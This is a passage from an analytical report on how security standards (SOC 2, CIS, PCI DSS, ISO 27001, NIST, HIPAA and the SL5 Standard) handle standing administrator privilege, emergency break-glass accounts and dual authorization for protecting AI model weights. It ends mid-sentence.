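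The AICPA revised the points of focus for its Trust Services Criteria in 2022. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stresses that the criteria did not change and that the revised points are not criteria. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the revised points encourage a broader view of access that covers contractors, vendors, and system and service accounts. This broader view is useful for an AI cluster, where a program that deploys software may hold more powerful permanent rights than any engineer.

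A SOC 2 examination starts with management's description of the system and management's written assertion that the controls are suitable. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and the design of the controls. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and results.

The result therefore depends on what the company wrote. Suppose its description includes this control:

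*The head of infrastructure reviews administrator rights every six months.*

The auditor might ask for the past year's two reviews, check that they took place, and see whether someone removed the rights that the reviewer rejected. The engineer could hold her rights all year without causing an audit exception.

Now suppose the company writes this:

*Administrator rights expire within two hours of approval.*

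SOC 2 does not require privileged access to expire, but a company can include expiry among its controls. The outside auditor then has to test it, and an account with permanent privileged rights would be an exception.

Even then, the auditor may look at only a sample. If forty engineers each get one grant a week, the system issues 2,080 grants a year. Suppose it fails to revoke 2 percent of them, or about 42. The chance that an auditor who checks 25 random grants misses every failure is

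0.98²⁵ ≈ 60 percent

An auditor would need to check about 149 grants to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the control is automated, she might instead inspect the settings and watch one grant expire, but this could miss an occasional fault. It would be better to compare the approval and removal times of all 2,080 grants, which a computer can do in seconds if the company keeps both records.

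SOC 2 has another weakness as evidence about model weights, because the AICPA ties a company's objectives in the examination to its commitments to customers and its system requirements. Customers usually want promises about their own data. If the developer has never promised them that it will protect its weights from its own staff, the auditor may spend little time on that risk, even when the weights are on a machine the audit covers. The developer could designate the weights as confidential information under the optional confidentiality category, since the AICPA includes trade secrets and intellectual property. That would give the auditor a clearer reason to examine who can read the weights.

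### CIS Controls v8.1

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, published version 8.1 of its Controls in 2024. Each control contains specific measures called safeguards, which CIS assigns to three cumulative implementation groups. Group 1 is the minimum for every organization, and Group 3 is for organizations with security specialists and sensitive data. An AI developer guarding valuable weights should aim for Group 3.

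| Safeguard | First group that includes it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4, dedicated administrator accounts | 1 | Keeps administrator rights on separate accounts and off those used for everyday work |
| 6.1, access granting | 1 | Follows a documented process when someone joins or changes role |
| 6.2, access revoking | 1 | Disables accounts immediately when someone leaves, changes role or loses their rights |
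| 6.8, role-based access control | 3 | Documents the rights each role needs and reviews privileges at least once a year |

CIS Safeguard 5.4 separates a person's administrator account from their ordinary account. If an engineer opens a malicious attachment from her ordinary account, the attacker does not immediately get administrator rights. But her administrator account can remain active indefinitely. Safeguards 6.1 and 6.2 apply when her employment or role changes, so a two-hour job within the same role needn't trigger either.

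Only Group 3 includes the annual review in 6.8, so a smaller company can complete Group 1 without it. Group 1 does include checking at least every quarter that active accounts are authorized, and disabling dormant accounts after 45 days where the system supports this. Neither measure affects an engineer who is authorized to hold an account and uses it every week.

CIS also puts dedicated computers or virtual machines for administrative work in Group 3. These would make it harder to steal the engineer's active session through a browser or email program, which partly makes up for the lack of a time limit. They would not stop the engineer herself from copying the weights.

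### PCI DSS v4.0.1

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, published PCI DSS version 4.0.1 in 2024. The standard is much more specific than ISO/IEC 27001 about reviews and certain types of account.

PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.2 bases each user's access on their job and limits it to the least privilege they need. Like NIST's AC-6, this limits the breadth of access more clearly than its duration. Under 7.2.3, authorized personnel must approve the privileges. Under 7.2.4, user accounts and their privileges must be reviewed at least once every six months, and management must confirm that the access remains appropriate. Compared with an annual review, this halves the average time the engineer could keep rights she no longer needs, from six months to three.

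PCI DSS requirement 8.2.7 applies to accounts that third parties use for remote access to support or maintain systems. The company must enable these accounts only for the period needed, disable them when they are not in use, and monitor them for unexpected activity. If a storage vendor's technician and a company engineer have the same administrator rights and each spend two hours a week on the same server, the company must disable the technician's remote account between jobs but can leave the engineer's account active all week.

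A company has some reasons to treat a vendor's technician differently from an employee. It knows less about the vendor's staff and security, and may not hear promptly when the technician leaves. But a stolen employee password gives an attacker the same rights, and an employee is at least as well placed to steal data. A company that already has software for opening and closing vendors' accounts could also use it for its own administrators.

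PCI DSS also restricts accounts that don't identify the person using them. Requirement 8.2.2 allows shared accounts only in exceptional circumstances, and only for as long as those circumstances require. The company must document the reason, get management's explicit approval and confirm who is using the account. Requirement 8.6.1 places similar conditions on people who log in through an account meant for a system or application. If the engineer used the storage service's own account to fix a fault, she would need approval and a time limit that PCI DSS does not require for her personal administrator account.

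### A permanent administrator under the four standards

Suppose the company's head of infrastructure approved the engineer's administrator account when she joined and reviews it every six months. She uses a separate account for email and logs in with multifactor authentication, and the company records her privileged actions. The company disables the accounts of departing staff on their last day. Her rights have no expiry date, and nobody approves individual uses of them. She also administers the company's billing servers, which brings her within the scope of PCI DSS.

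| Clause | What the company can show | Could it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, 8.2 | Restricted membership, initial approval and logs | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27001, 5.18 | Grants, reviews and removals that follow its policy | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27002, advice on expiry and time windows | Nothing | It does not follow the advice, but can still get the certificate |
| SOC 2, CC6.1 and CC6.2 | Multifactor login; approval before it issued her credentials | Yes |
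| SOC 2, CC6.3 | A documented role and periodic reviews | Yes, if the reviews took place as described |
| CIS 5.4 | Separate accounts for administration and email | Yes |
| CIS 6.1 and 6.2 | Documented processes for joining, moving and leaving | Yes |
| CIS 6.8 | Defined roles and a review twice a year | Yes |
| PCI DSS 7.2.2 and 7.2.3 | Rights that match her job, with approval | Yes |
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | Six-monthly reviews that management has confirmed | Yes |
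| PCI DSS 8.2.7 | No third-party remote account | Does not apply to her |
| PCI DSS 8.2.2 and 8.6.1 | She uses only her own named account | No breach |

These results assume that the rest of each assessment goes well and that she needs the rights for her job. If her account could also read customer records that she never works with, an assessor could object under the ISO access policy, CC6.3 or PCI DSS 7.2.2. An assessor could also object to a missed review. In a SOC 2 type 2 report it would appear as an exception, although one exception doesn't necessarily lead to a negative opinion.

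As with NIST's AC-6, an assessor might argue that least privilege should limit how long access lasts as well as how much it includes, and the advice in ISO/IEC 27002 supports this. However, PCI DSS explicitly limits how long suppliers' remote accounts and shared accounts can be used, which suggests that its general least-privilege rule does not already limit duration for everyone.

### Second approvers

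None of the four standards requires a second person to approve each use of privileged access. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends that the information's owner authorize access rights, and says that separate management approval can also be appropriate. It also suggests that one person approve the rights and another set them up. These steps happen when the company grants access, so an engineer with permanent rights would go through them once.

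SOC 2 and the CIS Controls let a company rely on one initial approval. If a company adds a second approver to its SOC 2 description, an auditor can test that control. ISO/IEC 27001 also lets an organization design its own controls, so a developer's Statement of Applicability could include two-person approval for copying model weights.

PCI DSS comes closest to requiring multi-party access, in two narrow cases. Management must approve exceptions that let people use shared or system accounts. Under requirement 3.7.6, companies whose staff manually handle unencrypted cryptographic keys must use split knowledge and dual control, so that no one person knows the whole key or can carry out the operation alone. This rule covers keys that protect stored card data, so it would not apply to a key that decrypts model weights, although a developer could use the same procedure.

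Mappings between standards can also hide gaps. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2* links control 8.2 to 134 controls in 35 other frameworks, including just-in-time administration from Australia's Essential Eight and dual authorization from NIST SP 800-172. A company can meet control 8.2 without implementing either.

Mappings also depend heavily on how close a match their makers require. The AICPA's own mapping of its criteria to SP 800-53 has 385 pairs of related items, while Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* keeps 135 of them. The selection relied on three independent ratings by AI models, so the smaller number is not authoritative either. A customer who wants to know whether a developer uses dual authorization should ask about that control directly.

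### The evidence behind a certificate

An ISO certificate usually names the company, the standard and the scope, and refers to a Statement of Applicability. To learn about standing privilege, a customer would need the Statement itself and the company's rules for control 8.2. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require the company to publish either.

A SOC 2 type 2 report contains more useful detail, but according to Blanco and Best's appendix, it is restricted to the company and others who know enough about the system, such as customers and business partners. The public may see only a SOC 3 report, which has the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results. That report might show that access controls met the criteria but not whether any administrator's rights expired.

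The opinion also covers a past period. In a SOC 3 report on Verisign's system for signing the root zone of the internet's domain name system, the auditor warns that controls may not always operate effectively and that the system may change later. If a developer added a permanent administrator the day after the period ended, the existing report would stay the same.

A customer with access to a developer's SOC 2 type 2 report can check whether the system description includes the machines that store the weights. The customer can then look for a control stating how long administrator rights last, the number of grants the auditor tested, and any grants that stayed active past that limit. If the description mentions only periodic reviews, the auditor can give a clean opinion even if every administrator holds permanent rights.

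## Emergency access when normal approval is unavailable

Administrators who must request their privileges can't get them when the request system fails. Most companies check logins through an identity provider, a central service that confirms who each user is. If it fails, the PAM software can't verify who is asking for access, so it can't safely grant any. The people who could repair the identity provider can't log in either. Administrators also can't get privileges when the software is working but every approver is asleep or on a plane.

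The company therefore needs a credential that exists before the emergency and doesn't depend on whatever has failed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organization without one can lose all administrative control of its cloud directory and would then have to wait for Microsoft's support staff. A single overly broad login policy or a broken approval chain could cause this.

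### Emergency accounts and accounts of last resort

People use "break-glass account" for two different things, which NIST separates in its discussion of AC-2.

An organization creates an **emergency account** during a crisis, when someone needs access faster than the normal process allows. For example, the administrator on duty might open one for a storage specialist who has to help at midnight when her manager isn't answering. NIST accepts that this may bypass normal authorization, but AC-2(2) requires the system to remove or disable the account after a period the organization has chosen. The same requirement applies to ordinary temporary accounts.

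An **account of last resort** is set up before an emergency. NIST's examples include local accounts for use when network resources are unavailable. A machine checks a local account against its own list of users, without contacting a central service. According to NIST, accounts of last resort stay available and have no automatic disabling or removal date.

AC-2(2) therefore governs emergency accounts but not accounts of last resort. If a machine disabled its last-resort login after 72 hours, an outage on the fourth day would lock everyone out. An emergency account cannot replace that login, because somebody has to log in to create one.

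Microsoft's term "emergency access account" can mislead an assessor because it refers to a permanent account, which in NIST's terms is an account of last resort. A company that says its emergency accounts comply with AC-2(2) should be able to say whether they are permanent or were created for a specific emergency. The emergency label could also hide ordinary standing privilege. NIST describes accounts of last resort as infrequently used, so an engineer who logs in to one every week is using it as a normal administrator account.

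AC-2(3) is also a problem because its rule on inactive accounts makes no exception for accounts of last resort. The CIS Controls and Australia's Essential Eight both set the inactivity limit at 45 days. If a company applied that limit and tested its last-resort account every 90 days, the account would work for 45 days after each test and be disabled for the next 45. NIST's discussion of AC-2 supports exempting the account, but the company should write the exemption into its security plan. Otherwise, a script that enforces the inactivity rule may disable the account without anyone noticing until they need it.

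### What six provisions specify

The table covers five existing provisions and one proposed revision.

| Provision | Storage of the credential | Holders | Alerts | Time limit | Review afterwards | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA emergency access procedure, current | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | General duty to record and examine system activity | Not specified |
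| HIPAA Security Rule, 2025 proposal | Not specified | Not specified | Real-time alerts about signs of unauthorized activity | Not specified | A security official reviews any substitute for multifactor login | At least every 12 months |
| IEC 62443-3-3, supervisor override | No separate credential | Supervisors | Not specified | Configurable | Not specified | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC 27002, control 8.2 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The window the approved work needs | Logs of all privileged access; regular review of privileged users | Not specified |
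| DoD activity 1.4.1 | Under the control of a PAM tool, where the application supports one | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| CISA's assumption about emergency accounts | "Strong security measures" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

**HIPAA.** The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. It would apply to an AI developer only if the developer did such work. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires these organizations to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. It marks these procedures as "Required", but marks automatic logoff as "Addressable", which lets an organization document why the measure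 is unsuitable and use an alternative.

The procedure concerns only access to data, so a hospital could comply by making sure that doctors can read records during an outage, even if its administrators cannot repair the login service. The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user, and a shared emergency login makes that tracking difficult. The hospital could give each doctor a separate emergency login, or keep a signed record of who used the shared one and when.

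The Department of Health and Human Services' proposed *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would make emergency access requirements more demanding by calling for written and technical procedures, tested for effectiveness at least once a year. It would also let an organization forgo multifactor authentication in an emergency where using it is infeasible. The organization would have to document the exception as it happened and put substitute protections in place, with the approval and signature of its security official.

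None of this is in force. The final HIPAA rule that the department announced on November 16, 2026 amends the separate Privacy Rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*, although some descriptions called it a security update. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* reports that the government now lists the Security Rule revision as a long-term action, after previously projecting a decision for May 2026.

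**Supervisor override.** An enhancement to SR 2.1 in the industrial standard IEC 62443-3-3 lets a supervisor override a user's permissions for a configurable time or sequence of events. A plant operator who has to open a valve immediately could do so without switching to a more privileged account. The override is faster than normal approval, but it still needs a supervisor who is present and working authorization software, so it would not by itself help if that software failed.

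ISO/IEC 27002 uses "break-glass procedure" to mean temporary access for approved work, so it doesn't cover cases where an engineer can't reach an approver. A company that follows this advice still has to write its own emergency procedure.

Under Defense Department (DoD) activity 1.4.1, components are expected to use the PAM tool to control an application's emergency and built-in accounts if the application supports PAM. Built-in accounts, such as "root" on a Linux machine, come with the product. In the same list of capabilities, under multifactor authentication, DoD calls it critical to retire local and built-in accounts. A component can follow both instructions by retiring the accounts it can do without and controlling the rest with the PAM tool.

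A PAM tool records each retrieval of an emergency password stored in it and can change the password after use. But if people log in to the tool through the identity provider, they can't retrieve the passwords when the provider is down. The component therefore needs either a way into the PAM tool that doesn't depend on the identity provider or a copy of the most important passwords elsewhere. Activity 1.2.5 covers a related problem by letting environments with poor or interrupted connections use local capabilities while disconnected, but it is an Advanced activity and doesn't mention emergency credentials.

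CISA publishes baselines of required and recommended settings for common cloud services. Its directive BOD 25-01 makes a defined set of these settings mandatory for federal civilian agencies, and CISA strongly recommends them to everyone else. The baseline for Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, mentions emergency accounts in its opening assumptions. It notes that some of the linked Microsoft instructions assume an agency has already created these accounts and protected their credentials well, but this note does not require agencies to create them.

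The baseline's other settings show why an agency would want one. An agency must block any user whom Microsoft's software rates as high risk, and the user stays blocked until an administrator fixes the account. If the software wrongly flagged every administrator at once, nobody would be left to unblock them. CISA recommends that agencies first run a new login policy in a mode that only reports what it would have done, and test it thoroughly before turning it on, which reduces the risk of agencies locking themselves out.

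Vendor guidance is more specific about storage than any of these provisions. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with strong random passwords, and storing the passwords in separate secure physical locations that no one can open alone. Tenable's *1.6 Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined*, a copy of an older configuration checklist, specifies passwords of at least 16 characters and accounts that are not named after a person.

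### The identity provider fails at three in the morning

A faulty cleanup job on the engineer's cluster is deleting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model in training, every five minutes. The identity provider is down, so her normal login fails and the PAM tool can't give her a two-hour grant.

Microsoft recommends making its two emergency accounts "cloud-only", meaning they exist only in its cloud directory and don't depend on the customer's own servers. They help if a login policy is wrong or the customer's own login server has failed, but they don't work if the identity provider that is down is Entra ID itself. In that case, the engineer needs a local account on the cluster, which NIST calls an account of last resort.

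The company could store the whole password in one sealed envelope, or divide it so that two people must cooperate to recover it. The following invented figures illustrate the drawbacks of each choice.

If the credentials are in a single envelope, the engineer drives to the office, opens the safe, logs in and stops the job after ten minutes. She loses two checkpoints.

With a split password, she has one part and needs her colleague's. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that he answers and the job stops after 20 minutes, and a 10 percent chance that she can't reach him until nine o'clock, six hours later. The average delay is

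0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 360 = 54 minutes

Most of that average comes from the nights when he doesn't answer and she loses 72 checkpoints. If a third holder is added and any two of the three can recover the password, she needs to reach only one of two colleagues. If whether one can be reached doesn't depend on the other, her chance of finding one rises to 99 percent and the average delay falls to about 23 minutes.

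The split password is much better protected against misuse. An earlier example assumed that one colleague in 200 would help steal the weights. On the same assumption, and treating people's honesty as independent:

| Arrangement | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance that enough holders would misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One envelope that any of three people can open alone | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 percent, or 1 in 67 |
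| Password split between two people | 54 minutes | 6 hours | 1 in 40,000 |
| Any two of three people | 23 minutes | 6 hours | About 1 in 13,000 |

Requiring two of the same three people makes misuse about 200 times less likely and adds 13 minutes to the average delay. The advantage would be smaller in practice because colleagues can influence each other and an outsider might trick an honest holder. An attacker could cause the outage, then phone the colleague and pretend to be the engineer. The colleague should call the engineer back on a number he already has before reading out his part.

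The company also has to split the password so that neither holder can easily guess the other's part. If it cuts a 16-character password of random letters and digits in half, each holder has only eight characters to guess, which leaves about 218 trillion possibilities. A holder who has obtained the hash, the scrambled version of the password that the machine stores, and can test ten billion guesses a second could try them all in about six hours. The company can avoid this by using the key-splitting method described earlier or a 32-character password with 16 characters for each holder.

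Neither arrangement is clearly right for every emergency. The engineer doesn't need to read the weights to stop a job. The company could use the single envelope for the password to an account that can only stop jobs and cut network connections, and split the password for full administrator rights. Someone who misused the envelope could still cause an expensive interruption, but could not use it to copy a model. The engineer would stop the job in ten minutes, and repairs that needed wider access could wait for her colleague. This works only if the limited account can't do more than intended, so the company should have someone try to read a weight file with it.

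After the engineer opens the envelope, she knows the password and has standing privilege until someone changes it. A timer on the cluster could disable the account two hours after its first use, without relying on the identity provider. A long outage might outlast the timer, which is a good reason to keep a second account's password in a different safe.

Whenever anyone uses the account, the company should also alert people other than the holders, by a route that doesn't depend on the identity provider. The cluster should copy its logs to another machine as it writes them, because a full administrator could otherwise delete the record of what she did. The next day, someone else can compare the commands in the log with the fault she was fixing.

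### The conflict with zero standing privilege

Some organizations aim for zero standing privilege, meaning nobody has privileged access outside an approved period. Taken literally, this goal is incompatible with keeping a working account of last resort. For example, Microsoft recommends permanently assigning both emergency accounts the Global Administrator role, which CISA lists as highly privileged.

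A sealed account should appear in the company's count of standing privileges, as a deliberate exception, because its rights are permanent even though its password is kept in a safe. Nobody types the password into a laptop during ordinary work, so an attacker can't capture it with a fake login page or steal it from an open session. But the seal protects only the company's copy of the password. An attacker who has already taken over another powerful account may be able to reset the password remotely and use the sealed account's rights.

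Emergency accounts may also need weaker login checks than other accounts. Microsoft recommends excluding at least one of them from multifactor requirements and from all conditional access policies (the rules that decide who may log in, from where and with what proof). CISA's baseline requires phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for all users, and its instructions for applying that policy show no exclusions. An agency that uses both documents has to decide which to follow for these accounts.

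An organization can avoid part of the conflict by locking physical security keys in the safes, since CISA accepts FIDO2 keys, a common type, as phishing-resistant. The emergency account would then pass the multifactor check even if the administrators' phones or smart cards were useless. The keys would not help if the login policy were faulty and rejected everyone. Only excluding the account from the policy deals with that case, and this leaves a very powerful account protected only by a password. Long random passwords and an immediate alert reduce the risk, but the organization should recognize that it has accepted the risk that remains.

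CISA warns that exceptions to conditional access can bypass critical controls, and recommends monitoring for unintended ones. An intruder who added his own account to the exclusion list would be exempt from the same controls as the emergency account. If the list should contain only one account, a script can check it every few minutes.

### How often to test

An emergency password can stop working without anyone noticing, for example when someone rebuilds the cluster's machines and leaves out the local account. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of this each month and only a test would reveal it. With one test a year, as in the HIPAA proposal, the password would be broken about 11 percent of the time on average. With a test every three months, it would be broken about 3 percent of the time.

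A company can test emergency access by disconnecting a few machines from the identity provider, having the holders retrieve the password at an inconvenient hour, and timing how long they take to stop a harmless job. This also shows whether the alert arrives and whether the timer disables the account. Logging in while the identity provider is reachable is a weak test, because the machine may still be consulting it in the background. After the test, the company has to change the password and seal the new one, because the testers know the old one.

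## Turning security levels into auditable controls for AI data centers

An auditor can't directly check whether an AI developer has reached one of RAND's security levels, because RAND defines each level by the attacker it should withstand. Several groups are trying to turn these levels, or the broader goal of a secure AI data center, into controls an auditor could check. The most detailed public attempt, the SL5 Standard, includes a control for dual authorization but lets each developer decide which actions need it. The standard does not require administrator rights to expire.

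### Why an auditor can't test for an attacker

SL5, the highest level, should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

If a developer hires ten skilled testers for a month to try to steal its weights and they succeed, it has clearly not reached SL5. Their failure would tell the developer little about whether it could stop an attacker with 1,000 people working for two years, which is 2,400 times as much labor.

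A clean record is also weak evidence. If a state attempted a theft once a year and had a 20 percent chance of success each time, the developer would still have about a 33 percent chance of going five years without a successful theft. The developer might also fail to notice a theft.

RAND lists security measures for each level, but *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as preliminary benchmarks that "roughly achieve" each level. That summary comes from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the RAND report that defines the levels. In a follow-up report on protecting AI developers' algorithmic insights, RAND calls its framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". An auditor could go through the list, but would have to decide what counts as having each measure.

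An overlay on NIST SP 800-53 can settle many of those decisions in advance by selecting controls, setting their parameters and adding guidance. An assessor can test whether copying a weight file requires a second person's approval by asking an engineer to try to copy one without it, but can't test whether a cluster would withstand a state's best operation.

Thiergart and colleagues chose this format partly because high-security organizations already use the catalog, and partly because an overlay shows what SL5 adds to existing baselines. But a developer that passes every control has only done what they thought necessary. Whether this would stop a state attacker remains a matter of judgment, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

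### What the SL5 Standard selects

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), dates from June 4 and contains 43 controls in 10 families.

The standard is voluntary. Its acknowledgments name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement, so their inclusion does not commit either company to the standard.

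It selects four items from the access control family:

| Control | What it requires | Does the standard fill in the blanks? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve listed actions | No |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Outside data stays in a staging area until it passes screening | Yes |
| AC-4(9), human reviews | People review data that automated screening has quarantined | Yes |
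| AC-4(15), detection of unsanctioned information | Screening looks for poisoned training data and other attacks on models | Yes |

Only AC-3(2) concerns administrators' actions, and it is the only one of the four without a value. Under the guidance, developers should emphasize operations on covered models (those the developer designates as needing SL5 protection) and on the keys that protect them. Dual authorization for weight operations must include at least one custodian, a person cleared at the highest of the standard's five staff sensitivity levels. The developer enforces the rule by splitting a key or by using software that holds the operation until it receives the approvals.

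This goes further than NIST's wording, which accepts any two authorized people. But the standard has no minimum list of actions that require two people. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for dual authorization of "critical operations involving covered models" without defining "critical". A developer could list deleting a model and leave out copying one. An assessor would have good grounds to object, since the custodian rule seems to imply that weight operations need two people. However, the standard doesn't define weight operations either.

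A developer could fill in the blank with a list like this:

- copying or exporting a covered model's weights, including checkpoints;
- using or changing the keys that decrypt them;
- authorizing new software to run on machines that can read them;
- raising the limit on outbound traffic from those machines;
- changing this list or the software that enforces it.

An assessor could then have one person attempt each action alone, using a harmless file.

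### Two people in the room

The standard also applies a two-person rule to physical access. All the hardware and access points of a developer's SL5 network must be inside Red Zones, hardened areas built to standards for US intelligence facilities. Under PE-2(3), only custodians may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

The engineer therefore couldn't use her administrator rights from home or while alone in the building. A colleague in the room might notice her plugging in a strange drive. But the rule doesn't require the colleague to watch her screen or approve her commands, so it is no substitute for dual authorization.

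The two-person rule also makes emergencies harder to handle. If the engineer comes in at three in the morning to open the safe that holds the emergency password, she can't work in the Red Zone until a second authorized person arrives. Keeping two people there around the clock would take 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Version 0.1 makes no exception for emergencies.

### Limits on what an administrator can do

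Other controls would limit the damage the engineer could do with these rights. The standard puts every system with direct access to covered models in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network. Under CM-7(5), only tested and signed software may run there, and the guidance bans interactive coding environments. This resembles just-enough administration, because the engineer couldn't write a copying script and run it on the spot.

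SC-49 requires AI chips to prevent the host machine from reading sensitive memory, even if someone has full administrator rights on it. This would address a weakness of key splitting, which leaves decrypted weights in memory while the model runs. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips don't fully meet this requirement. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor.

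SC-7(10) calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. The standard lets the developer set the cap. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days. A two-hour access grant would allow someone to copy 0.9 gigabytes, and thirteen weekly grants would allow about 1.2 percent of the model in a 90-day quarter. An intruder with standing privilege could copy about 97 percent of it in that time if nobody noticed.

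Such a cap makes expiring access much more useful. On the ten-gigabit link in the earlier example, a two-hour grant was long enough to make nine full copies. The benefit depends on the engineer being unable to raise the cap herself or leave a copying program running after her grant ends.

### Why time limits are missing

Version 0.1 sets no time limit on privileges because it does not select AC-2(6), AC-2(11) or any part of AC-6. It does schedule staff rescreening every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest, but a custodian who passes can keep her access. The developer's insider threat program can also suspend someone's access if somebody notices signs of risk.

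The omission follows from the scope of this version, which covers measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so they are not endorsing standing privilege.

The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A small company could probably install software for expiring access in that time. But the Defense Department roughly estimated 12 months for the first stage of a privileged access system and 22 for rule-based dynamic access. A developer's enclaves are far smaller than a military department, but if its tools don't support temporary rights, work on expiring access may also need to start early.

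A later version might not close the gap automatically. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department standard for cloud systems that handle classified information. That standard incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline and CNSS's instruction for national security systems. FedRAMP doesn't select AC-2(6), and it leaves the usage conditions in AC-2(11) to the provider. Unless another source supplies a limit, the task force will have to write one. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS, lists the next version and implementation guidance among the group's projects.

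The standard also doesn't require an outside auditor for the facilities. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits them, and the authors list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A customer should therefore ask who did the assessment as well as which controls the developer passed.

### RAND's SL3 standard and the CAISI framework

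Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay at NIST's online workshop of July 22–23, 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes the workshop as part of its work on standards for secure AI data centers, which the US government's AI Action Plan calls for.

Two other talks in the same session may matter more to developers in the near term. NIST (2026) lists them in the final agenda as "RAND SL3 Standard", by Jair Aguirre of RAND, and "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", by Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither the text of the standard nor that of the framework appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether either would make administrators' access expire, require a second approver or call for an independent audit.

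RAND intends SL3 to protect against organized cybercriminals and insiders, so a standard for that level should address an administrator acting alone to copy the weights. It probably includes dual authorization in some form, but this is a guess based on the level's definition. A developer that claims to meet the SL3 standard should identify the version and show its controls.

The CAISI framework may be part of a larger project. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a security framework for the entire data center as an ongoing effort. The document itself covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and personnel to related work.

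### Administrator access in NIST SP 800-239

NIST published SP 800-239 as an initial public draft on July 27, 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson invited comments until September 25. No final version appears to exist yet.

The draft analyzes threats and suggests solutions. It warns that administrators and other trusted staff could steal or sabotage models, and that data can leave very quickly. It also treats autonomous AI agents as insiders, so a developer that gives an agent administrator rights should decide when those rights expire, as it would for an engineer.

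An expiring grant can miss a second route to the same machine, as one of the threats shows. A baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that works independently of the main operating system. Administrators use it to restart the server, change its startup settings and update its firmware. If the engineer's operating system rights end after two hours but her controller login keeps working, she still has standing privilege over the server.

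Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, with continuous authentication and authorization of every user and device, but they don't mention just-in-time access or dual authorization. They come closest to dual authorization in a passage on human oversight, which calls for requiring final approval for critical actions. Their example is checking permissions, versions and approvals before a model goes into production, so they seem mainly concerned with mistakes.

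This could work as two-person control if the engineer requests an action and a colleague gives final approval. But if an automated process starts the action and the engineer approves it, only one person is involved. The draft doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the requester.

These gaps are understandable because SP 800-239 is a preliminary analysis. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data center security lacks established standards, and they want their work to support later guidelines. NIST plans to draw on SP 800-234, its overlay for high-performance computing, when it writes the guidelines. SP 800-239 describes useful threats for an assessor to ask about, but it has no access control requirement to test.

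### NIST's control overlays for AI systems

NIST is separately developing a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. In May 2026 slides, NIST (2026) still listed all five volumes as proposed. One is an overview, and the others cover predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and the development of secure AI systems. The development volume seems most relevant to a company that trains models and stores their weights.

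In its January outline for the predictive AI volume, NIST (2026) assumed that an organization had already implemented the moderate baseline, and asked for comments on that assumption. That baseline allows administrators to have permanent privileged access and to take individual actions without anyone's approval, so any stricter rule would have to come from the overlay.

The assumption is reasonable for a company that uses an AI product to forecast sales, but much weaker for a developer whose weights a foreign state might want. NIST could choose a higher baseline for the development volume, or keep the moderate baseline and add the missing controls.

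### Does the high baseline solve the problem?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends the higher starting point in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026). The report examines how widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, apply to data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training.

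Several of the gaps concern hardware and networks. For example, ordinary data centers inspect much of their traffic at the perimeter, but the networks that connect AI chips carry huge volumes of traffic internally and have no comparable inspection points. The foundation also finds that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model.

Until an AI-specific standard exists, the foundation advises developers to start from NIST's high baseline and document where chip networks and management networks need compensating controls. It also recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and hardening access to baseboard management controllers.

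The high baseline is a better starting point than the moderate one because it adds usage conditions and monitoring for unusual use. But it still omits the two controls that most directly address standing privilege and administrators acting alone:

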